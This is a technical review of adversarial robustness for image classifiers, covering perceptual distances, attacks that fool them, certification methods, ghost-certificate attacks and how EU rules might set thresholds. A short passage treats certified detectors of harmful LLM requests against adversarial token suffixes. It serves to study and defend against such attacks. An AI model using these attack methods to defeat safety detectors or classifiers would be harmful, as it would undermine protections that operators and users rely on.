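The crop's LPIPS score is about the same as that of an attack at 8/255, but its SSIM score is closer to that of an attack at 16/255. The 8/255 attack that Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured scores as milder than the crop on both measures, but people may still be able to see it. When Ghildyal and Liu showed people patches shifted by two pixels, 44% of the answers were "different". Khanmohammadi and colleagues say that some of their perturbations are visible on close inspection, and they don't claim invisibility.

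Neither team measured what observers noticed at each LPIPS value, so none of these numbers is a visibility threshold. Eddoubi and colleagues say this themselves and decline to call their perturbations imperceptible. LPIPS also varies widely between images at the same perturbation size. At 8/255, the LPIPS values in RAID have a mean of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.07. The highest value that Khanmohammadi and colleagues found at 8/255 was 0.385, almost the RAID average for 32/255. To set a visibility threshold in LPIPS, a tester would have to show people images at several LPIPS values and fit a detection curve, as with a pixel norm.

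### Scoring a change by its direction

LPIPS and SSIM measure how different two images look. But if a model's answer should change only when the true label does, we need to measure whether a perturbation moves the image towards another class. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for this, called Projected Displacement.

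For an input x, every training example x̃ with a different label defines an unsafe direction:

u = (x̃ − x) / ‖x̃ − x‖₂

The score of a perturbation δ depends on how far it moves x along the unsafe direction it follows most closely. If we ignore any rescaling between directions, this distance is the largest value of ⟨δ, u⟩ over all unsafe directions u, where ⟨δ, u⟩ is the length of δ's projection onto u and negative values count as zero.

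Suppose an image has two pixels with values (100, 100), and the only training example from another class is (103, 104). The unsafe direction is (0.6, 0.8). The perturbation (3, 4) scores 5 because it leads straight to the other example. The perturbation (4, −3) has the same L2 size but scores 0 because it is perpendicular to the unsafe direction. The score also depends on size, so halving the first perturbation to (1.5, 2) halves its score to 2.5.

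Muthukumar and colleagues use a photograph of a rose hip as an example. Noise, motion blur and extra colour saturation can each reach an L-infinity size of 240/255 and leave the rose hip recognisable, while another change of the same size turns it into a different class. An L-infinity bound has to allow all four changes or none, but Projected Displacement gives the change of class a higher score than the other three.

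The method needs labelled examples from the classification task but no human similarity judgements or pre-trained network, so it could also suit data that has no perceptual distance yet. A developer can mark which pixels belong to the object, or add a hierarchy of classes, which could make confusing two breeds of dog count for less than confusing a dog with a lorry. The set of perturbations below any score is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its members. Attacks can therefore efficiently pull an image back inside the limit, and the team adapted AutoAttack to do this when testing models from RobustBench.

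On ImageNet, Projected Displacement was low for large-norm noise, blur and compression, but not for changes that altered the label. It was competitive with DreamSim, a leading learned distance, at distinguishing the two groups.

The main weakness of Projected Displacement is that it measures change only along directions that lead to images in the training data. A hand edit may turn one digit into another along a direction that no training example represents well. The measure probably also underrates strong noise. On a 224 × 224 photograph, random noise with a standard deviation of 50 grey levels has an L2 size of about 76 before any clipping. Its largest projection onto 50,000 fixed directions would typically be less than 1, whereas two ordinary ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart. The low score is right as long as people can still recognise the object, but it gives little warning when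 the noise becomes strong enough to hide it. Projected Displacement is also unsuitable for a noticing threshold, because it can give an obvious change a score near zero.

### Attacks on the distance itself

A learned distance is a neural network, and small perturbations can fool it as they fool a classifier. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo et al., 2023) tested this on NIGHTS, a dataset in which people chose which of two images was more like a reference image. DreamSim combines three large image networks and was trained further on these choices. The table shows how often each distance agreed with people when an attacker could change the reference image by a given L2 size. Guessing would give 50%.

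| Distance | No attack | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 93.9% | 29.9% | 8.4% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 46.3% | 16.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| LipSim | 85.6% | 82.9% | 79.8% | 72.2% | 61.8% |

An L2 change of 2.0 spread over a 224 × 224 picture moves each value by about 1.3 grey levels, which few people would notice, but it is enough to make DreamSim's judgments differ from people's almost every time. In a separate test on 500 photographs, changes of size 1.0 raised the DreamSim distance between a photograph and its altered copy to about 0.6 on average, a value more typical of visibly different pictures.

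When a distance defines the threat model, an invisible change with a large distance falls outside the bound, so a model can meet the requirement without withstanding that change. If a visible change has a small distance, the requirement includes changes that people would notice, or even ones that alter the label.

LPIPS is also vulnerable to adversarial attacks. *R-LPIPS* (2023) reports that LPIPS's agreement with human choices fell by up to 15.15% under L-infinity attacks and 8% under L2 attacks. Changes of at most 0.05 per value, about 13 grey levels, could also produce large LPIPS distances.

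Training against attacks helps considerably. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image network on L-infinity attacks of 4/255 so that an attacked image kept nearly the same features as the original. One version's agreement with human judgments on NIGHTS rose from 85.1% to 91.1% without an attack, and from 0.0% to 71.8% under attack at 4/255. The gain without an attack is unusual, because robust training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

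The same network did much worse on BAPPS, with 74.1% agreement without an attack and 20.3% under attack. In NIGHTS, people judge similarity in features such as pose, perspective, colour and the number of items, while in BAPPS they judge which corruption of a small patch looks closer to the original. The BAPPS task is more like noticing a perturbation, and even the improved distance is still easy to attack on it.

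### What the certificates cover

LipSim comes with a proof. Its network f is 1-Lipschitz, which means that its output never moves further than its input does in L2, and each output has length 1. The distance between two images is d(x, y) = 1 − ⟨f(x), f(y)⟩. If an attacker adds δ to x, the distance changes by

|⟨f(x + δ) − f(x), f(y)⟩| ≤ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ · ‖f(y)‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂

so a change of L2 size 0.1 can never move the distance by more than 0.1.

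A similar argument certifies LipSim's choice between two candidate images x₀ and x₁. The choice cannot change until the perturbation reaches

R = |d(x, x₀) − d(x, x₁)| / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂

If the candidates are at distances 0.30 and 0.20 and their features are 0.5 apart, the certified radius is 0.2.

The LipSim version with the strongest certificates at small radii agreed with people on 82.9% of unaltered examples. Its certified agreement was 66.4% at a radius of 0.14 (36/255), 44.9% at 0.28 and 23.5% at 0.42. The version in the table above had 11.2% certified agreement at 0.42, but agreed with people 82.9% of the time under attack at 0.5. DreamSim agreed with people 96.2% of the time without an attack, which shows how much accuracy is lost in exchange for LipSim's guarantee.

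Earlier certificates relied on random noise. Center smoothing, from 2021, returns the centre of a ball that contains at least half of a network's outputs for noisy copies of an input. Its proof relies on the triangle inequality, which says that the distance between two points is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. Many perceptual distances don't satisfy this inequality. For feature vectors at 0°, 45° and 90°, the distance 1 − cos is 0.29 between each neighbouring pair but 1 between the outer two, which is more than 0.29 + 0.29. Ghazanfari and colleagues explain that the proof then has to use an approximate version of the inequality, which makes its bounds very loose. They add that processing many noisy copies of each input is slow.

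*FS-IQA* (2025) certifies networks that grade image quality. It combines smoothing in the network's features with a median, and returns upper and lower limits on the grade for any change to the image up to a stated L2 size. For networks that compare an image with a reference, the limits cover changes to the distorted image but not to the reference.

All these guarantees limit how far a pixel change can move a distance, a choice or a grade. It is harder to prove that a classifier's prediction stays the same for every image within a given perceptual distance of the original. With LipSim, every change of L2 size up to ε stays within a perceptual distance of ε, but the reverse does not hold, because a useful perceptual distance gives small values to some changes with a large L2 size, such as slight shifts. An L2 certificate for the classifier therefore covers only part of the perceptual region.

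That region also has a complicated shape, because a neural network defines it. Laidlaw and colleagues could only approximate the step that moves an image back inside it. One ImageNet-100 classifier's accuracy under perceptual PGD was 45.2% with one approximation and 28.7% with another. If testers cannot search the region reliably, a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness.

Robustness is easy to prove if the classifier uses only the features φ that define the distance ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖₂. If the score for class i is wᵢ · φ(x), a change within distance ε can reduce the lead of class i over class j by at most ε‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₂, so the prediction stays the same if the top class i leads every other class j by more than this amount. But the guarantee does not cover an invisible change that moves the features farther than ε, and the attacks on CLIP and DreamSim show how easily that can happen. Features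 like LipSim's would prevent this for small L2 changes, but they match human judgments of unaltered images less often than DreamSim's do.

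## Certifying a model at the chosen threshold

Nobody can yet prove much about a whole perceptual region, so nearly all certificates for classifiers use a pixel norm. The three common methods are bound propagation, which works mainly in L-infinity, and Lipschitz margins and randomized smoothing, which work best in L2.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation starts from the range of values each pixel could take within epsilon and calculates, layer by layer, the range of every later value in the network. If the correct class still scores higher than every other class in the worst case, no perturbation within epsilon can change the prediction.

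Suppose a tiny network has one input, x = 0.5. It computes a = 2x and b = x, and the correct class leads by a − b. With an epsilon of 0.1, a lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and b between 0.4 and 0.6. The lead is at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, which proves that the answer is stable. With an epsilon of 0.2, a can be as low as 0.6 and b as high as 0.7, so the calculated minimum lead is −0.1 and the proof fails. But the actual lead is 2x − x = x, which never falls below 0.3. The calculated minimum is too low because it combines the lowest a with the highest b, although both depend on the same x, and this kind of error builds up in a deep network.

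A complete verifier removes the slack by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one until it finds a proof or a counterexample. Its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that verifiers cannot, in a reasonable time, certify networks trained only on attacks.

Developers therefore train networks to be easy to verify, by including the calculated bounds in the training error. The crude intervals used above work better for this than tighter bounds, apparently because the error then changes more smoothly during training. The resulting networks are less accurate on unaltered images. Newer methods blend the two kinds of training:

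training error = α · (error from the bounds) + (1 − α) · (error under attack)

An α of 0 gives ordinary training on attacked images, and an α of 1 trains on the bounds alone.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that most papers reported a single setting of such trade-offs, often tuned by hand. When they tuned every method systematically and compared the whole range of trade-offs, recent progress was smaller than it had appeared, especially at larger perturbation sizes.

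### Lipschitz margins

A network has a Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. LipSim, the perceptual distance described earlier, uses a network with L = 1. For a classifier and L2 perturbations, the certified radius is

R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

The √2 comes from the smallest L2 change in the scores that erases a lead of m, which lowers the top score by m/2 and raises the next by m/2. This change has length m/√2, so the input has to move at least m/(√2 · L). With L = 1 and top scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the radius is 0.35. This certificate takes the least computation because one run of the network gives both scores.

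Finding a useful value of L is hard. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid upper limit, but 20 layers with a constant of 1.5 each give about 3,300. Designers instead keep every layer's constant at 1, often by using orthogonal weight matrices, which can rotate or reflect their input but not stretch it. Training also has to widen the top score's lead over the others, since a small lead gives a certified radius close to zero.

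In their tutorial on these networks, *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) compare two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network's top class led by 10.2, but a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 0.07 was enough to erase that lead. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image. They also point out that attention, the central operation in transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant, and they know of no transformer with certificates of this kind as large as those of convolutional networks.

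### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with almost any classifier, including a transformer. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. The certificate applies to this vote and not to the original classifier, so the operator has to deploy the voting procedure too.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that the winning class is chosen on a noisy copy. The certified L2 radius is

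R = σ · z(p)

where z is the function used earlier to calculate d′. The formula holds because moving the input by an L2 distance r can lower z(p) by at most r/σ. The winner is safe as long as p stays above one half, where z is 0.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, z(p) is 2.33 and the certified radius is 1.16. A perturbation of size 1 could lower z(p) by at most 2, to 0.33, so the winning class would keep at least 63% of the vote.

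A certifier that also estimates the runner-up's probability can use

R = (σ/2) · (z(p₁) − z(p₂))

If the two leading classes have probabilities of 60% and 10%, this gives a radius of 0.38 at the same noise level, compared with 0.13 from the simpler formula. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2023) notes that the most popular smoothing method uses only the simpler formula in its published experiments.

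Noise with a σ of 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 127 grey levels, which is too much for an ordinary classifier to recognize most pictures. Recent systems therefore pass each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, before classifying it.

### What a limited number of samples can prove

The certifier estimates p from n noisy copies and uses a cautious lower limit on p in the formula. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies agree, the limit is about 98.9% and the radius in the example falls only from 1.16 to 1.15.

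Even if all n votes agree, p may be less than 1. A class with probability p wins all n votes with probability pⁿ, so with an error allowance of α the lower limit on p is α^(1/n). For 100,000 copies and an allowance of 0.1%, the limit is 0.99993, so the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8 times the noise level, however robust the classifier is.

| Copies, all agreeing | Largest radius | With σ = 0.25 | With σ = 0.5 | With σ = 1.0 |
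|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.20 σ | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 3.81 σ | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35 σ | 1.09 | 2.17 | 4.35 |

The error allowance applies to each image separately. If a tester certifies 10,000 images, up to ten on average could receive a radius based on an overestimate of p.

An L2 certificate must have a radius of at least 1.74 to cover every L-infinity change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, so the radius of 1.16 is well short of what is needed. To reach 1.74 at σ = 0.5, the winning class would need a probability of at least 99.97%, and the certifier would need about 27,000 noisy copies of the image, all classified the same way. At σ = 0.25, it would need about four trillion copies. At σ = 1.0, a probability of 96% is enough, but the noise makes the classifier much less accurate.

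Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, report certified accuracies for an existing smoothed classifier on CIFAR-10, using 10,000 copies per image:

| Noise σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 7.3% |

The zeros result from the sampling limit. At σ = 0.25, no image can receive a radius above 0.80 from 10,000 copies, so the zero at 1.0 does not mean that an attack of that size would succeed.

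The new method uses another smoothed model to choose the noise level for each image. An attacker might change that choice, so the final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii. The method certified 8.8% of images at a radius of 1.75, the best result among the methods the paper tabulates, though smoothed classifiers trained for large radii can certify more. On a single graphics card, certifying one image took 14 seconds with ordinary smoothing and 23 seconds with the new method.

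### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters, far larger than most earlier ones. The table shows their best results alongside smoothing results from Sun and colleagues and from *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026). The latter lists figures for DensePure, a smoothing method that uses a diffusion model.

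| Dataset | L2 bound | Method | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | LipNeXt | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | LipNeXt | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | LipNeXt | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | LipNeXt | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | LipNeXt | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | DensePure | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | DensePure | 42.2% |

The 57.0% at the customary bound of 0.5 came from ready-made components and could be higher, since Sun and colleagues note that fine-tuning the classifier can improve such systems significantly. The best CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench keep about 85% accuracy under attack at the same bound.

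On ImageNet, smoothing achieves much higher certified accuracy. DensePure reaches 67.0% at a radius of 1.0. Certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius, so DensePure's must be at least as high at 0.14, where LipNeXt reaches 41.2%. But smoothing certificates have a small chance of error, and DensePure took about twelve times as long to run as plain smoothing. LipNeXt needs one run per image, and its proof involves no sampling.

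The ranking of models also depends on the bound. Hu and colleagues compare CIFAR-10 networks trained without synthetic images. At a bound of 0.14, the better of the two LipNeXt models reached a certified accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 64.0% for AOL, an older design. At 0.42, AOL led by 49.0% to 45.9%.

At 8/255 in L-infinity, the CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench whose proof nearly matched its attack result has a certified accuracy of 32.24%. SortNet, a 2022 design with a Lipschitz constant of 1 in that norm, reached about 40%. The record accuracy under attack is 73.71%. Because these figures describe different networks, the gap of more than 30 points shows how much measured robustness a developer currently gives up to obtain a proof, not how uncertain we are about a single model.

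For a single model, the gap depends on how tight the proof is. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) compared certified radii with the perturbations that an attack needed on rotated MNIST digits. On the 82 images where the attack succeeded, it needed perturbations 3.4 times the certified radius on average. On the other 18, it found no successful perturbation within its search limit, so the average over all 100 images would be higher.

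Several teams are trying to narrow the gap. De Palma trains networks to stay easy to verify while imitating the internal features of an attack-trained network. This method significantly improved the trade-off between certified accuracy and accuracy on unaltered images, but did not close the gap. More data also helps Lipschitz networks, though slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

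### Thresholds that proofs cannot reach

The usual ImageNet bound of 4/255 is too large for L2 smoothing to certify. On a 224 × 224 photograph, changing every value by that much gives an L2 distance of 6.1. With 100,000 noisy copies, the certified radius is at most 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 1.6, or about 407 grey levels, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

Bound propagation does not fill this gap. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) follows recent practice in using seven-layer networks and testing them at up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 1/255 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. By comparison, attack tests at 4/255 are routine. *VanillaBench* counted 30 robust ImageNet models tested this way, and the best models on RobustBench keep about 60% accuracy.

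Current proofs therefore cannot certify a useful ImageNet classifier at the thresholds estimated earlier for when people notice changes to photographs, roughly 4 to 10 grey levels. They also cannot cover slight shifts and rotations, unless they bound the displacement or angle instead of a pixel norm.

Small L2 bounds are within reach. At 0.14, LipNeXt's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 11 points below its 92.7% accuracy on unaltered images.

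### A stable answer can be wrong

Cullen and colleagues (2025) argue that people read too much into certificates. A certificate shows only that the model gives the same answer everywhere within the radius, not that the answer is correct or that nobody has tampered with the input. If an attacker has already pushed an image into the wrong class, the wrong answer can also be stable and receive a certificate.

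If a classifier favours the same class with a probability of 0.75 whatever the input, smoothing with σ = 0.5 would give every image a certified radius of 0.34, including the images the classifier gets wrong.

Certified accuracy on a test set avoids this objection because it counts only correct answers. The constant classifier would score 10% on ten equally common classes. The problem arises after deployment, when nobody has the correct labels.

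A certificate is still useful when the operator cannot see the original image. Suppose the received image has a certified radius of at least ε, and an attacker could have moved the original by no more than ε. The original then lies within the certified region, so the model would have given it the same answer, and the attacker cannot have changed the result. The answer can be wrong only if the model would also be wrong on the original or the attacker exceeded the assumed limit.

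Vo, Haq and colleagues, in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, show what can happen when an attacker exceeds the chosen threshold. They altered ImageNet photographs so that smoothed classifiers, including DensePure, gave wrong answers with large certified radii, some larger than those of the original photographs. In one example, the original had a radius of 0.40 and the altered version 1.23, but the alteration had an L2 size of 4. The original was therefore far outside the altered image's certified region, and both certificates were valid. Vo and colleagues also say that their attack does not invalidate the certificates.

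The paper describes the changes as imperceptible, but its study with human viewers does not establish this. Participants saw two altered images, one from the new attack and one from an older attack, and chose which looked more natural. They preferred the new attack's image 58% to 74% of the time, depending on the perturbation size. This shows that the new attack's images look more natural than the older attack's, but testing whether people notice the changes would also have required unaltered photographs.

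The result still matters for setting a threshold, because a radius of 1.23 is no reason to trust the answer if an attacker can make a change of size 4 without arousing suspicion. A large certified radius is not evidence that an image is clean, so an operator who ranks images by radius could trust manipulated ones most.

Cullen and colleagues consider the reply that a partial guarantee is still an improvement, and that current users are specialists who understand its limits. They accept that certificates can improve security, but worry that the word "guarantee" will lead people to neglect other protections. They also warn that attackers can use certificates to learn where not to search, and recommend showing them only to people with trusted access. This helps less against attackers who have the model, because they can compute the certificates themselves.

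The critique is right about how people may misread certificates, but certificates still have their main advantage. Unlike a failed attack, a sound certificate rules out any successful attack within the bound, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

An operator can accept only answers with a certified radius of at least ε and send the rest to a person. An attacker limited to ε can then force extra reviews but cannot turn a correct answer into an accepted wrong one. With Lipschitz margins, a perturbation of size ε lowers the radius by at most ε, so an image that starts with a radius of at least 2ε will still be accepted. LipNeXt's certified accuracy at a radius of 0.28 therefore implies that, for an ε of 0.14, at least 68.6% of CIFAR-10 test images would be classified correctly and accepted under any attack of that size.

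That percentage is an average, and an attacker may be free to choose among the other images. Cullen and colleagues made this point in 2023 and recommended examining the certificates of individual inputs as well as the overall certified accuracy.

### Mistakes in the certifier

A certificate can also be false because of a flaw in the software, even if the underlying proof is correct. Brau and colleagues describe a check of the published code for GloRo, a well-known Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on an even larger share.

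The usual way of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below. If the estimate stops early at 0.8 when the true value is 1, every certified radius is 25% too large. Other methods approach the true value from above and avoid this error. Rounding can also cause errors. LipNeXt trains with reduced numerical precision, so its guarantee depends on the arithmetic as well as the theorem.

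Testers can look for such mistakes by attacking the certified model inside its stated radii. If the certification method doesn't use sampling, one successful attack there proves the certificate wrong.

### Certificates for text

Certificates for text measure perturbation size by the number of edits, since text has no grey levels. A Lipschitz certificate can cover all texts within a stated number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of the original. Smoothing can replace randomly chosen tokens (the words or word fragments a language model processes) instead of adding noise to pixels.

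In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) certified detectors that use language models to flag harmful requests. For a detector based on GPT-4o, the certificate covered an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the request. For one based on Llama-3-8B, the average was 6.41 when an attacker could change only tokens in a suffix added to the request.

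A token count, like a pixel norm, is a poor guide to meaning. Adding "not" can reverse an instruction, while replacing ten words with synonyms may leave its meaning intact. Chen and colleagues argue that 20 tokens added to the end of a harmful request are enough to make it safe. A detector certified against every such ending would have to keep flagging the request even after it became safe.

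## Setting the threshold and stating the claim

Attack tests and proofs can check a model against any epsilon, but someone has to choose the epsilon and decide how many failures are acceptable. European law does not yet set either number.

### What the law and certifiers require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the article sets no metrics or thresholds. Those details are supposed to come from harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists robustness among the requested subjects. Companies don't have to follow the standards, but a system that meets them is presumed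 to comply with the Act.

As of December 2026, the robustness standard is unfinished. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body, dates the draft on accuracy and robustness to January 2027, though the abstract describes a document on transparency. DIN also lists a separate part on accuracy that began only in August 2026, so the committee seems to be dividing up the subject again. A standard on quality management was approved in June, but iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still lists it as not harmonised under the Act. Even if it were harmonised, it would not set an epsilon, because it covers how a company organises its work.

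Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation gave developers of standalone high-risk systems another 16 months, until 2 December 2027. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters for thresholds because a tolerable failure rate is partly a value judgement, and the people it affects can hardly contest a number that a committee sets in private.

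Existing international standards describe methods. ISO/IEC 24029-1 surveys ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. According to Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, the second part covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness. A user can apply such a method at a perturbation size of 1/255 or 8/255, but still has to decide which is needed. Tamponi and colleagues expect a planned third part to cover adversarial robustness, but doubt that it can be specific enough for every use.

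TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, has audited AI systems against its own catalogue of requirements. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, describe a three-part assessment of adversarial robustness:

- The developer identifies possible attacks, which generally requires a meaningful way to measure the size of a change.
- The developer assesses possible defences and whether they are feasible.
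- The model undergoes current attacks suited to its type and use. If it has a specific defence, the assessment also measures how much robustness that defence adds.

Schweighofer and colleagues do not prescribe an epsilon in their assessment. They mention 8/255 only as a common choice for images, and attribute it to the sensitivity of human perception. Experiments with observers do not support that justification well. They also state that their scheme is not an accredited assessment under the AI Act.

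They are more definite about failure rates. The developer has to set minimum performance requirements early, based on the system's purpose, its legal obligations and a risk analysis. The model must then beat those requirements by a statistically significant margin on independent test data. In their example, the requirement is 90% accuracy and the model scores 94%. With 100 test cases, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit is 88.5%, so the model has not shown that it meets the requirement. With 200 cases, the limit is 90.4% and the model passes.

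Each added requirement gives a bad model another chance to pass a test by luck. If a model falls just short of five independent requirements, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing it, the chance of at least one wrong pass is 23%. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so that each has a 1% chance of a wrong pass, keeps the overall chance below 5%.

### Fixing the numbers before the test

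In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want a public authority to fix two numbers before anyone tests the system. The first is the input neighbourhood, the range of variation within which the system must behave consistently, and the second is the highest acceptable probability of failure. They compare the second to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate in exchange for mobility. The developer then runs a statistical test, and the system passes if an upper bound on its failure rate is below the authority's maximum.

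This order prevents a more fragile model from ending up with an easier requirement, which can happen when the threshold is derived from attacks. It also makes the value judgement visible.

Levy and Perl say that the test measures random failures, not resistance to attack. For each input, it generates random variations within the neighbourhood and records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It checks whether these confidences follow a normal distribution, transforms them if they do not, and uses the fitted curve to estimate how often the model would give a wrong answer. A second step averages these estimates over many inputs and adds a margin for sampling error. Levy and Perl also warn that random sampling may miss a narrow region where the model fails. An attacker would search for such a region, so a model that fails on one random variation in a billion could still fail every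 time under attack.

Their main example, an automatic braking system, has a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, borrowed from aviation. This number is hard to test. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which for a margin t and an error allowance α requires

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

inputs. With t = 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a thousand images per second, the test would take over 70 million years. A plain count with no failures at all would need 4.6 billion images, which is less hopeless but still a lot of pedestrians. And both calculations give a probability per image, while the requirement is per hour.

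The fitted curve does not solve this, because a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations out on a normal curve, where a moderate sample contains no data to check the fit. Levy and Perl cite a comparison with exact calculations on small networks in which the estimates were off by less than 1%. An error of that size is acceptable when the tolerance is 5%, but not when it is one in a billion. They present the braking case as a proof of concept and leave certifying a deployed system to future work.

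The proposal is still useful against attackers if the strongest available attacks replace the random variations. The authority fixes both numbers, the tester draws inputs at random, and the attacks search the neighbourhood of each input. The failure rate is then the share of inputs on which an attack succeeded.

### A list of changes for each use

Tamponi and colleagues start from the kinds of change a system will encounter. They compare two networks that detect disease in medical images. Researchers tested one, for kidney cancer, with six adversarial attacks at three strengths each, and the other, for tuberculosis, by training it on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and trying it on American ones. Both studies measured robustness, but passing one test would be little evidence of passing the other. Tamponi and colleagues therefore want a list of relevant perturbations for each field and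 a shared repository of test methods that developers can add to as attacks change.

A list of perturbations alone is too easy to satisfy, because a developer told to test rotation could test just one degree. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) describes a more useful list for a weld inspection system, for which experts specified rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to 5 millimetres. An authority can add a failure rate to each entry of such a list, so the two proposals are compatible.

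Levy and Perl do something similar for the braking system. They divide the neighbourhood into glare, lens damage and sensor noise, weight the failure probability for each by how often it occurs, and require the total to stay below the limit. This works for weather and wear, but an attacker picks the kind of change that works best, however rare it is in nature. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of inputs under each of two common kinds of change and on 40% under a third that makes up one case in a thousand. The weighted failure rate is 0.14%, but an attacker who can produce the third kind succeeds 40% of the time. For deliberate changes, the limit has to apply to the kind of change with the highest failure probability.

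### The German traffic-sign tests

*Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021), a study by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the company LatticeFlow, gives an example of such a list. The researchers trained two networks to recognise 43 types of German traffic sign. One took images of 32 × 32 pixels, and the other, pretrained on ImageNet, took images of 299 × 299 pixels. During training, the researchers rotated the images by up to 15 degrees, cropped them to between 60% and 100% of their side length, and varied brightness, contrast and colour by a factor of up to 0.1.

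The robustness scores below are the shares of correctly classified pictures for which the tests found no variation that caused an error.

| Change | Small network | Pre-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without changes | 97.4% | 99.0% |
| Rotation | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.5% | 98.8% |
| Scaling | 89.0% | 96.9% |
| Brightness, whole picture | 93.9% | 96.6% |
| Brightness, varying across the picture | 37.4% | 56.1% |
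| A few pixels changed freely (L0) | 61.3% | 96.8% |
| Every pixel changed slightly (L-infinity) | 53.5% | 2.1% |
| One sticker on the sign | 33.8% | 27.2% |

The pre-trained network looks better in every row except the last two. Someone choosing between the networks on accuracy, noise and rotation would pick it, even though an L-infinity attack defeats it almost every time. The sticker result is more worrying for both networks, because stickers are common on city signs and applying them takes no expertise.

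Combining changes caused more failures. In one case, 94.7% of pictures survived shifting and 93.0% survived scaling, but only 85.5% survived both together. About 88% would have survived if the two kinds of failure had been independent and the combination had caused no new failures.

Berghoff and colleagues give the exact test ranges in a separate technical report, so the 53.5% for L-infinity cannot by itself support a claim about a particular epsilon. They also set no pass mark, though they call it audacious to use such brittle models where safety or security is at stake. The two networks were developed with few resources, and a carmaker's would probably do better. Berghoff and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mainly natural changes, and targeted attacks only to a limited extent, and they call for compulsory test criteria for both.

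### Choosing between noticing and recognition

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues at the train manufacturer Alstom suggest that the change needed to fool a model should be large enough either for people to perceive it or to justify the model's mistake. The first condition corresponds to the noticing threshold and the second roughly to the recognition threshold. These thresholds can be far apart, and the choice between them should depend on what people do in the finished system.

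The noticing threshold matters if someone inspects the input and can act on what they see. If the model acts alone, a visible change does as much damage as an invisible one, and the recognition threshold applies.

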